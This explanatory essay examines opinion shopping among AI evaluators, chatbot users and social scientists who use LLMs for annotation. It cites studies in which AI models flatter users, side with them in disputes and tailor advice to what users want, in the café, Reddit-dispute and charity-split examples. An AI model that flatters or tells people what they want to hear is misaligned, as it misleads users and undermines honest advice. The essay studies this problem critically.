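Even an evaluator that keeps its access may be unable to show readers what it saw. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports, with the full versions going to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Companies have sensitive information to protect, but readers of the public version would have to trust the auditor's judgment of evidence they could not see.

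### What Gujarat had that AI oversight lacks

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In 2009, 42 firms were working for the factories in the study, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it needed. Far fewer organisations can audit AI, and Brundage and colleagues count increasing their number without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. They suggest that several evaluators could combine their expertise where no single one has enough. Choosing at random from a handful of candidates would reduce the company's influence, but the company could also end up with an evaluator who lacks the right skills.

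Pollution was also easy to measure in Gujarat. A second laboratory could visit the same chimney a few days later and show that a reading was wrong, and the researchers could use the difference to set the auditor's pay. There is no comparable way to measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. If two evaluators disagree, an outsider may be unable to tell whether one of them was catering to the company.

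Narrower claims are easier to re-check. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a test of whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, or confirm that a promised safeguard exists. Random re-checks of this kind might discourage evaluators from making false reports, but not from interpreting the results favourably.

Gujarat's regulator could make a factory accept an assigned auditor, and could cut off its electricity if the readings were bad enough. AI companies mostly negotiate with their evaluators one contract at a time. Brundage and colleagues want governments to back an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company audits. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power before the experiment, when factories chose and paid their auditors and 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as within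 the limit.

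## Users who ask AI models until one agrees

A person who asks an AI model for advice can get another opinion in seconds, usually at no extra cost and without anyone else knowing, whereas an AI company has to negotiate a contract before an outside evaluator gives an opinion on its model. For example, a man who wants to leave his job and open a café with his family's savings might ask a chatbot whether the plan is sound. If it advises against the plan, he can keep asking until he gets a different answer.

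### Three cheap ways to ask again

The quickest way is to press the regenerate button. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. Suppose the model endorses the café in 30 per cent of its answers. By the same arithmetic as for the homeowner's engineers, the man's chance of getting at least one endorsement in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and in ten tries it is 97 per cent. The most useful fact about the model's advice is that it endorses the café 30 per cent of the time, and regenerating the answer doesn't change that rate.

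He can also reword the question, for instance by leaving out the size of the loan or saying how much he wants the café, which can raise the chance of a yes on every try. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people said which way they were leaning on a decision and then discussed it with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported their leaning. If the man's enthusiasm raised the endorsement rate from 30 to 50 per cent, he would get at least one yes in five tries 97 per cent of the time.

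Objecting to an answer is another way of rewording the question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined 32,340 responses that models gave after a user had challenged their answer. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of the responses and gave way, fully or partly, in at most 35 per cent. But they validated the user in 85 per cent and openly resisted in only 2 per cent. Many users who object therefore get sympathy but no change in the advice, and those who want agreement may mistake the sympathy for it.

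Finally, he can put the question to another company's model, though the answers will vary less than he might expect. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, each stating a leaning, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

All three moves have honest uses. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues asked ten people who regularly used several AI models to keep a diary for four days. Four of them checked important answers with a different model. Others reworded a request because they thought they had explained it badly. One participant, a computer science student, said he would "grill the model until it passes the criteria", meaning he would give it more test cases. That is harmless because the test cases show whether the result works, whereas the man with the café has no such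 test until he has spent the savings.

### Why five answers are not five opinions

Asking many advisers can be a good way to find the truth. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of advisers grows, provided they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to AI. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

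The same 20 advisers also help an opinion shopper, because there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one gives the wrong answer.

Five answers from one model are not independent, because they all come from the same training. If that training left the model with an error about small businesses, the model will tend to repeat it. Suppose a model answers correctly nine times out of ten on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and wrongly nine times out of ten on the other 20 per cent, where its training was misleading. Overall it is right 74 per cent of the time. The table compares this model with independent advisers who are also right 74 per cent of the time, assuming yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

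| Answers, all agreeing | Chance they are right: independent advisers | Chance they are right: one model asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 80% |

Even if this model gives the same answer every time the user asks, that answer is at most 80 per cent likely to be right, because repeating a question cannot show whether the model learned the wrong answer to it.

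Models from different companies probably fall between these two columns. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions, so a new model can add information. But the models may share training data, and when they share mistakes, they are all wrong together more often. People tend to overlook this and treat related opinions as independent.

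Repeating a question is still useful if the user keeps every answer. Some AI systems generate many answers to one question and choose the most common. The man with the café could do the same, and would learn that the model usually advises against his plan. He loses that information if he stops at the first yes and forgets the earlier answers.

### When the user is also the audience

Companies that shop for auditors and litigants who shop for experts hide the refusals from other people. The man with the café may be trying to convince only himself, and he has seen every refusal. Forcing him to disclose them would achieve nothing, because he already has the information he needs to discount the favourable answer.

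He can still misjudge it, because he decides which answers count. One of Pyo's participants compared a user who is dissatisfied after a lazily written request to a bad driver who blames the car. Blaming the request is sensible if the request left something out, but it also gives a user a reason to ignore an answer he dislikes. He is unlikely to look for faults in a request that produced the answer he wanted.

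*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how a chatbot can mislead even a user who doesn't want flattery. In the paper's model, a person forms a hypothesis and mentions it to a chatbot, which responds with examples that fit it. The person takes the examples as new evidence, although the chatbot chose them because of what the person said. On average, such people get no closer to the truth, but each becomes more confident in their first idea.

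They tested this on 557 people, who saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, but would have to drop the guess after seeing 10-4-18.

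When participants saw random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those whose sequences came from a chatbot with no special instructions about which ones to offer. This second group's confidence also rose about as much as that of participants whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants were not opinion shopping, since they took whatever sequence came next. A user who also regenerates unwelcome answers would add his own filtering to the chatbot's.

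### Showing the answer to someone else

The man's wife may have to agree before he can spend the savings. If he shows her a screenshot of the one favourable answer, she is in the same position as the home buyer who sees one engineer's letter and does not know about the others. She cannot see how often he asked, how he worded the question or which models he tried.

Even an AI model's first answer would be weak evidence of who is right in a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. A model that endorses a husband's account of an argument would probably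 also endorse his wife's if she asked.

Knowing that the advice came from an AI may not protect her much. In one of Cheng's experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but it affected their judgment just as much. They were reading advice about their own behaviour, though, and a wife reading advice to her husband may be more critical.

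An employee can show an agreeable answer to a manager in the same way. Unlike investors and jurors, the manager can put the question to the same model for almost nothing. She could ask the employee for the exact wording of the question, run it several times, and then try a version that does not reveal what the employee wants. This check poses little risk to an employee who was not shopping for an answer.

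She learns more from a link to the full conversation than from a screenshot, because the link shows the wording, but it may still leave out the failed attempts. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through such links. The data they list for each platform include citations, timestamps and model versions, but not answers the user discarded.

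### How common it is

The missing answers also make it hard to know how many users behave like the man with the café. Collections of shared conversations are poor evidence, since people choose which conversations to publish. Pyo's diaries recorded which model people used, why they chose it, what they asked and how satisfied they were, but not whether the final answer matched what they had hoped to hear. The diaries also covered only ten people in their twenties, who could not represent users in general.

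*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many of these users did the opposite of opinion shopping: they suspected ChatGPT of flattering them, so they put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or reworded it, to see whether the answer changed. One startup founder deliberately proposed bad ideas and found that ChatGPT approved them all. The researchers had searched for posts about flattery, so they were likely to find people annoyed by it.

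Some users wanted affirmation, particularly those coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation. A lonely person who asks for comfort may not be trying to justify a decision, so seeking agreement is not always opinion shopping.

None of these three studies measures how often people keep asking until a model agrees. An AI company could estimate this from its own records by comparing how often users regenerate answers that support their plans with how often they regenerate answers that oppose them. If users regenerate opposing answers much more often and stop as soon as they get support, many of them are probably opinion shopping. Some would still be correcting real mistakes, and reading a sample of the conversations could help distinguish them from the shoppers.

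### Which advisers people pick

Researchers know more about how people choose an adviser before hearing its answer. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that checked political headlines. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. In one of their two studies, 293 Americans chose between the bots after seeing a list of each one's typical sources, such as The Guardian or Fox News.

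The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8 per cent of liberals and 75.4 per cent of moderates, while the right-leaning bot attracted 64.2 per cent of conservatives. The left-leaning bot's sources may have had wider appeal, so the gap between liberals and conservatives does not prove that liberals are keener on agreement.

Choosing a like-minded bot did little harm in this experiment because both bots were usually right. Each gave the correct verdict on at least 80 per cent of both true and false headlines, and had to cite a fact-checking organisation such as Snopes where possible. Participants' trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a bot correctly called it true, but fell by about as much when a bot wrongly called it false. A person who picks an adviser for its politics therefore depends heavily on its accuracy.

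Participants also had to use the same bot for all eight headlines, so the study measures which bot they chose, not whether they would ask another after a verdict they disliked.

People seem to make similar choices outside the laboratory. He et al. summarise preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) on the social network X, where users can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. Republicans tended to choose Grok, whose developer set it up to be "not woke", over the more neutral Perplexity. Demand for this kind of fact-checking was growing in both parties.

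*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated sharing a user's outlook from telling the user what to do in an experiment with 121 people in the US and the UK. Participants first answered a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and said which adviser they would rather ask.

One dilemma might be whether to accept a promotion or have more time with one's children. For a participant who put family first, one adviser would recommend family time because the children need it. Another would also recommend family time, but because refusing the promotion leaves the participant free for a better job later. The third would recommend the promotion because the money would help the family, so it would share the participant's values but not the decision those values seem to favour.

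People chose advisers that shared their reasons but not their decision 40 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose these advisers about 10 percentage points more often than those that shared only their decision, and about 8 points more often than those that shared both. If people wanted only agreement with their decision, they should have chosen these advisers least often.

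But the researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some of those who chose the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with it. The preference also weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, including drafting messages and acting on their behalf. They then moved towards the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision. Participants chose no adviser in 12 per cent of choices about consultations, and in 38 per cent when the AI would act alone.

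### Whether people want more flattery

If people use flattering models more, AI companies have a reason to supply them, and nobody would need to ask repeatedly to get agreement. Two large studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting findings on whether people do use them more.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who spoke to the affirming chatbot became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to come back. Some described such models as "objective" or "honest".

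Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 people and gave each ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one also instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Afterwards they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task.

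The extra flattery reduced the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65 per cent. This result is only marginally significant, so it is stronger evidence that people did not want the extra flattery than that they disliked it. They also found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
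|---|---|---|
| Subject of the advice | The user's own behaviour in a dispute | 30 tasks, mostly about money |
| Flattering chatbot compared with | One that disapproved of the user | An ordinary, mildly flattering one |
| Measure of demand | Stated likelihood of returning | A choice that the researchers carried out for 1% of participants |
| Effect of flattery on demand | 13% higher | 1.5 percentage points lower |

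The comparison chatbot probably explains most of the difference. People may well prefer a supportive chatbot to a critical one and still find an ordinary one supportive enough. Both results would then be correct, but for different parts of the same scale. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

The subject probably matters too. Someone who earns a bonus for estimating a tax bill correctly has a reason to want accuracy, while someone who has quarrelled with a friend may care more about being in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Their participants were less keen to use a chatbot to discuss moral tasks than tasks with a correct answer. A test would settle the matter if it offered disapproving, ordinary and extra-flattering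 chatbots for the same personal disputes and let people choose which to use next.

The two studies also differ on what AI advice does to decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning. Participants who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive the two groups apart. With the more flattering chatbot, nearly all of the narrowing disappeared, but the groups still did not move apart.

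The likely reason is that a flattering chatbot still mentions the other side. About 38 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and the user was most likely to have missed those arguments. This benefit depends on users being unable to start again, as participants had only one conversation for each task. A user who discards the conversations that raise doubts and keeps one that does not would lose most of it.

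Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so their results cannot show whether people would have judged themselves better without asking anyone. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

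The AI affirmed the user's intentions in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. Participants thought the AI was more trustworthy and gave better advice than the human advisers. They also thought advisers who agreed with them, whether AI or human, were less manipulative. But donations did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging £26 after AI advice, £28 after human advice and £30 with no advice.

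When the researchers asked the AI directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named an amount in conversation with users, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. This resembles telling users what they want to hear, which would leave them no need to keep asking, although the AI may partly have been taking their circumstances into account.

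### When competition among AI companies helps users

In the models of credit ratings by Skreta and Veldkamp and by Bolton and colleagues, competition between agencies makes ratings less reliable because issuers choose the agency and investors bear the losses. An AI user, by contrast, both chooses the model and bears the consequences of taking its advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can then give users good advice even if no company shares their interests.

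In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company cares about patients but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose drugs A, B and C would do a patient 6, 5 and 4 units of good, and each company values a prescription of its own drug at 3 extra units.

| Doctor prescribes | Good to patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Value to company C | Average of the companies |
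|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Drug B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Drug C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Companies B and C would each rather sell their own drug than see the doctor prescribe the best one. But the average of the three companies' values ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would, because their biases cancel out. The general condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's interests:

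user's benefit ≈ w₁ × (company 1's benefit) + w₂ × (company 2's benefit) + … + a constant

Suppose all the models steered the doctor to drug C. Switching to drug A would raise the average from 5 to 7, and because none of the weights can be negative, at least one company must gain. In this case both A and B would. Either could offer an honest model, win the doctor as a customer and end up better off, so a market in which every model gives bad advice cannot last. The same reasoning applies whenever the condition holds and the companies have the information needed to give good advice.

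*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. If companies can give each user a personalised model, competition works for each user separately. But if every company has to offer one model to everybody, the market can settle into a state where no model tells anyone anything useful. A company may hold back information that would help one user because it dislikes what another user would do with it.

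The theory requires the companies' biases to differ. If every company gains when users spend more time chatting, and flattery keeps them chatting, no mix of the companies' interests will cancel out the bias toward flattery. Collina and colleagues found that combinations of AI models matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did. This is some evidence that the models differ, but not that the companies' commercial interests do.

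The theory also depends on how users choose a model. In the version closest to a real market, the user tries each model on many questions, works out which one leads to the best decisions on average, and then relies on it for everything. An opinion shopper instead compares the models' answers to a particular question and picks the model that gave the answer they wanted. If users chose this way, companies would compete to make models that agree with them.

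Cheng's results suggest that some users choose AI models that agree with them when their own conduct is at issue. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more encouraging for ordinary decisions. Their participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, and they found the newer model more useful. Across the 54 other models tested, flattery had not increased significantly since 2024.

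### Showing the spread of answers

A chatbot could answer an important question 20 times in the background and report that 6 of the answers favoured the café and 14 opposed it. The man would gain nothing by pressing the button again, because he would already know how often the answer was yes. The company would have to pay for 20 answers instead of one, so it might reserve this for high-stakes decisions.

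Users would have to learn that a result of six out of 20 describes how the model answers, and does not mean that the café has a 30 per cent chance of success. Sasahara and colleagues also show that honest advisers often disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will disagree with the others in 61 per cent of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong. A narrow majority can also be worth following. If 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time split 8 to 6, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

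Agreement can also mislead if all 20 answers come from one model and repeat the same mistake, so the display should state how many models it used. Sasahara and colleagues leave the effect of such displays on people to future experiments, and some users may find the displays confusing.

Pyo and colleagues propose a "task card" that users could carry from one model to another so that they don't have to explain everything again. The card would contain the goals, the constraints and what earlier models had said. It would also pass on the earlier refusals, much as a patient seeking an honest second opinion tells the new doctor what the first one found.

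The chatbot could show on every shared link how many times the user had regenerated the answer, so that the wife or manager who receives it can see the count. The user could avoid this by starting a new conversation or switching to another company's chatbot, where the count would start at zero. The wife or manager would do better to ask the question independently, in words that do not reveal which answer anybody wants.

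A user who has only himself to convince can follow the practice of drug trials by deciding in advance which models he will ask, how he will word the question and how many times he will ask it, and then counting every answer. This is voluntary, and the users most determined to get a yes are the least likely to do it.

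## Researchers who try AI models and prompts until a result appears

Social scientists also put the same question to several AI models and publish the answer. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing positions on the economy than Labour ones. She could pay assistants to label thousands of sentences as left-wing or right-wing, but it is much cheaper to have a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, label them by following a written instruction, or prompt.

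She then uses the labels to compare the share of right-wing sentences in each party's manifestos. A statistical test gives her a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the parties did not really differ. By convention, a gap with a p-value below 0.05 is called "statistically significant".

The researcher first has to choose a model, word the prompt and set how much randomness the model uses. Each combination of these choices, or configuration, is in effect a different adviser. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that even prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels, especially when the task calls for interpretation. The researcher is the client, and the audience is the journal's readers, who may see only the configuration she reports.

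Researchers have an honest reason to try several models and prompts. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that performance varied with the prompt, the task and the model, so models and prompts need testing on each new project. Testing becomes opinion shopping if researchers choose the configuration that gives the p-value they want instead of the one that best matches a sample of human labels.

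Readers often can't tell whether a researcher tried models and prompts until a result appeared. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined papers from eight flagship journals and found that LLM measurements often played a central role, but the checks on them were inconsistent and limited.

### How accurate labels can give a wrong result

A model can label nearly every text correctly and still give misleading results if it makes more mistakes for one group than the other. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, about half of them on a new antibiotic, with a model searching their medical notes for bad reactions. They set the drug's true effect on reactions at 1.0.

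A labeller that made random mistakes in 15 per cent of the notes gave an estimated effect of 0.62. A second labeller was 93.6 per cent accurate, but it missed a quarter of the reactions among patients on the new drug and almost none among the others. Its estimate was 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. A third was 93.8 per cent accurate, but most of the reactions it missed were in the comparison group, and its estimate was 1.43. A drug company could choose the second labeller and truthfully advertise its accuracy.

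Yang and Wang found similar differences when they reran two published studies, using eight models for each. In a trial of a literacy programme, the effect size was 0.44 when trained people scored the pupils' essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did. The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this, but two of the eight gave the opposite result.

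### How often a wrong answer is available

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much choice this gives a researcher. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how one configured the model, whether by accident or on purpose.

Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as detecting hate speech or sorting tweets by topic. They ran 18 models on these tasks with 199 prompts, five to seven per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. If the two tests differed on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction, they counted the model's result as wrong.

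The first two columns of the table show how often at least one configuration gave the error, so that a researcher who wanted it could have found it. The last column shows how often an honest researcher would make the error by chance, using GPT-4o with a randomly chosen prompt.

| Error | Available from any of the 18 models | Available from the seven best models | Made by GPT-4o with a random prompt |
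|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a significant difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 98.1% | 68.1% | 32% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% | – | 4% |

The models could also produce the correct conclusion for more than 96 per cent of the hypotheses, so the same set could support either side of most questions. Shopping among them was cheap. Baumann and colleagues paid by use only for the two GPT models, whose labels cost about $520 in total.

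Restricting the choice to the best models only partly solves the problem. Those seven models, with at least five prompts each, make about 35 configurations. If each configuration independently had a 27 per cent chance of a false positive, roughly their average, at least one would almost always produce a false positive. The actual figure is 70 per cent, about what four independent configurations would give. The models probably share many of their mistakes, and some comparisons are hard to get wrong.

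### The risk to an honest researcher

Baumann and colleagues summarise the accidental risk as the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no difference and one for those where they do. The average is about 31 per cent for GPT-4o (half of 26 + 32 + 4). For the smallest models it is about 50 per cent, only slightly better than the 53 per cent from assigning labels at random.

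Larger models were more reliable, but the gains shrank as size increased. Moving from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 8 billion cut the risk by 14 percentage points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures may overstate the risk with newer models.

Results close to the 0.05 threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70 per cent. But results with very low p-values could also be wrong, as could results from accurate configurations. On one task, a configuration scored 96 out of 100 for matching the human labels and still led to the wrong conclusion 16 per cent of the time.

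Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. In about 35 to 40 per cent of the wrong conclusions, the model's estimate did not differ detectably from the human one, but the result fell on the other side of the threshold. The human labels also covered only samples of texts, so conclusions drawn from them could be wrong about the wider world. This matters less for the first two columns of the table, because a researcher who can get either answer can choose the one they want, whichever is true.

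### What human labels can do

Researchers can check a model by labelling a small sample by hand. Baumann and colleagues found that researchers who used only 100 human labels got false positives about 10 per cent of the time. Combining those labels with the model's without correction gave a rate of 30 per cent or more. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20 per cent, lower than with any method that used AI.

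Statistical corrections combine a model's labels with people's. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes the main ones, such as prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model labels 40 per cent of all the Conservative sentences as right-wing. In a random sample that people have also labelled, the model labels 40 per cent as right-wing and the people label 34 per cent. In the simplest form of correction, the researcher subtracts the six-point difference from the model's overall figure.

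In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the best correction brought false positives down to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also make estimates more cautious, which raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher can also still shop for a result, because each configuration gives a slightly different corrected estimate and she can report the most convenient one.

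Some texts have no correct label to check against. Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the human labellers disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but only 60 per cent where the models disagreed. On such texts two configurations may both be defensible, so a researcher looking for a particular result probably has even more freedom to choose one that produces it.

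Researchers can also report every configuration they tried. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) offers a checklist that includes how often labels change between models, and the results with and without correction. Requiring a result to hold across several models or prompts makes it harder to shop for one. But readers have to trust that the list of configurations is complete, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) notes that published studies rarely document outright failures of the models.

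### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Registering an AI analysis in advance offers less protection than registering a drug trial, because a researcher can run the model before registering, while the results of a drug trial don't exist yet. A researcher can try 50 configurations in an afternoon, register the one that worked, and then present a repeat run as the first.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose avoiding this by running the analysis on a model that has not yet been released. The researcher develops her procedure on current models, then files a time-stamped plan with the exact prompt and settings, the statistical test and the treatment of unusable answers. She also specifies in the plan which future models will qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release does. When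 the first qualifying model comes out, she runs the plan on it and reports the result.

A researcher who commits to using the next AI model before it is released cannot shop for its answer, because she cannot consult it first. She can choose a prompt that exploits the quirks of today's models, but the next model may not share them.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions where the true answer was no effect. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged on which of two consecutive days each person ate fewer calories. These people had not been on a diet programme, but a dishonest researcher might want the second day to come out lower to make such a programme look effective.

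They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some prompts were neutral and others leading, such as one that called the diet programme promising. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3 per cent of the reviews AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53 per cent of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

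A configuration that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, about 73 per cent in both. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, when seven configurations worked on the latest model, GPT 5.4. Only one of them worked on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. The protocol still stopped at least 60 per cent of the hacks when a researcher picked her most successful configuration instead of a random one.

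### How much the experiment proves

The bar in the diary task was low. A result passed if the second day was picked in at least 53 of the 100 pairs, which coin tosses would achieve about 31 per cent of the time. A statistically significant result would need 59. By a count of the published results, 24 per cent of all usable combinations of model and configuration passed. Of the configurations that passed on one model, 27 per cent passed again on the next, so success on one model predicted almost nothing about the next, as one would expect if most of these hacks were luck.

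The review task shows more real carry-over between models. About 12 per cent of all combinations passed, but 26 per cent of those that passed on one model passed again on the next. Four of the six repeat passes came from prompts that gave the model ten reviews at a time.

Even if the hacks were luck, the protocol is useful because it gives the researcher one attempt instead of many. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration date had at least one configuration that produced a false result, and a researcher could have found it by trying many configurations.

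Thomas and colleagues also created real differences in the diary data, and the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. Someone registering on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

The protocol has other weaknesses:

- A researcher could privately register many plans and publish only the one that worked. Some registries block near-duplicates or make plans public after a set period, which helps.
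- Anyone with early access to an unreleased model could test it before committing.
- The evidence comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, so it may not apply to more complicated analyses.
- The next model may simply be wrong. Committing in advance prevents the researcher from choosing a convenient error, but not from making an honest one, so she still needs human labels.

AI agents that run whole studies make the problem larger, because they choose the statistical analysis as well as the labels. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that agents with different models and methodological preferences reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. Thomas and colleagues suggest building their protocol into these agents so that each commits to its procedure before the confirming model is available.

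### From labelled texts to everyday advice

Like the political scientist, the man who wants to open a café can consult many plausible advisers and report only one answer. Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that using only the best models would not solve this problem, because for most questions even those could produce a wrong answer.

But nobody can measure his error rate in the same way. Baumann and colleagues could count mistakes because people had already labelled the texts, and Thomas and colleagues could do so because they knew no effect existed. If a model advises against the café and he never opens it, he will not find out whether the advice was wrong.

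Readers can check published research, whereas a person who shops for advice may be the only one who hears it. A sceptic can run the published prompt and texts on other models. Rerunning the same configuration is a weak test, since the researcher may have chosen it because it gives that result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that even small changes in settings or computing environment can alter the output, so a failed rerun does not prove that the researcher shopped for the result.
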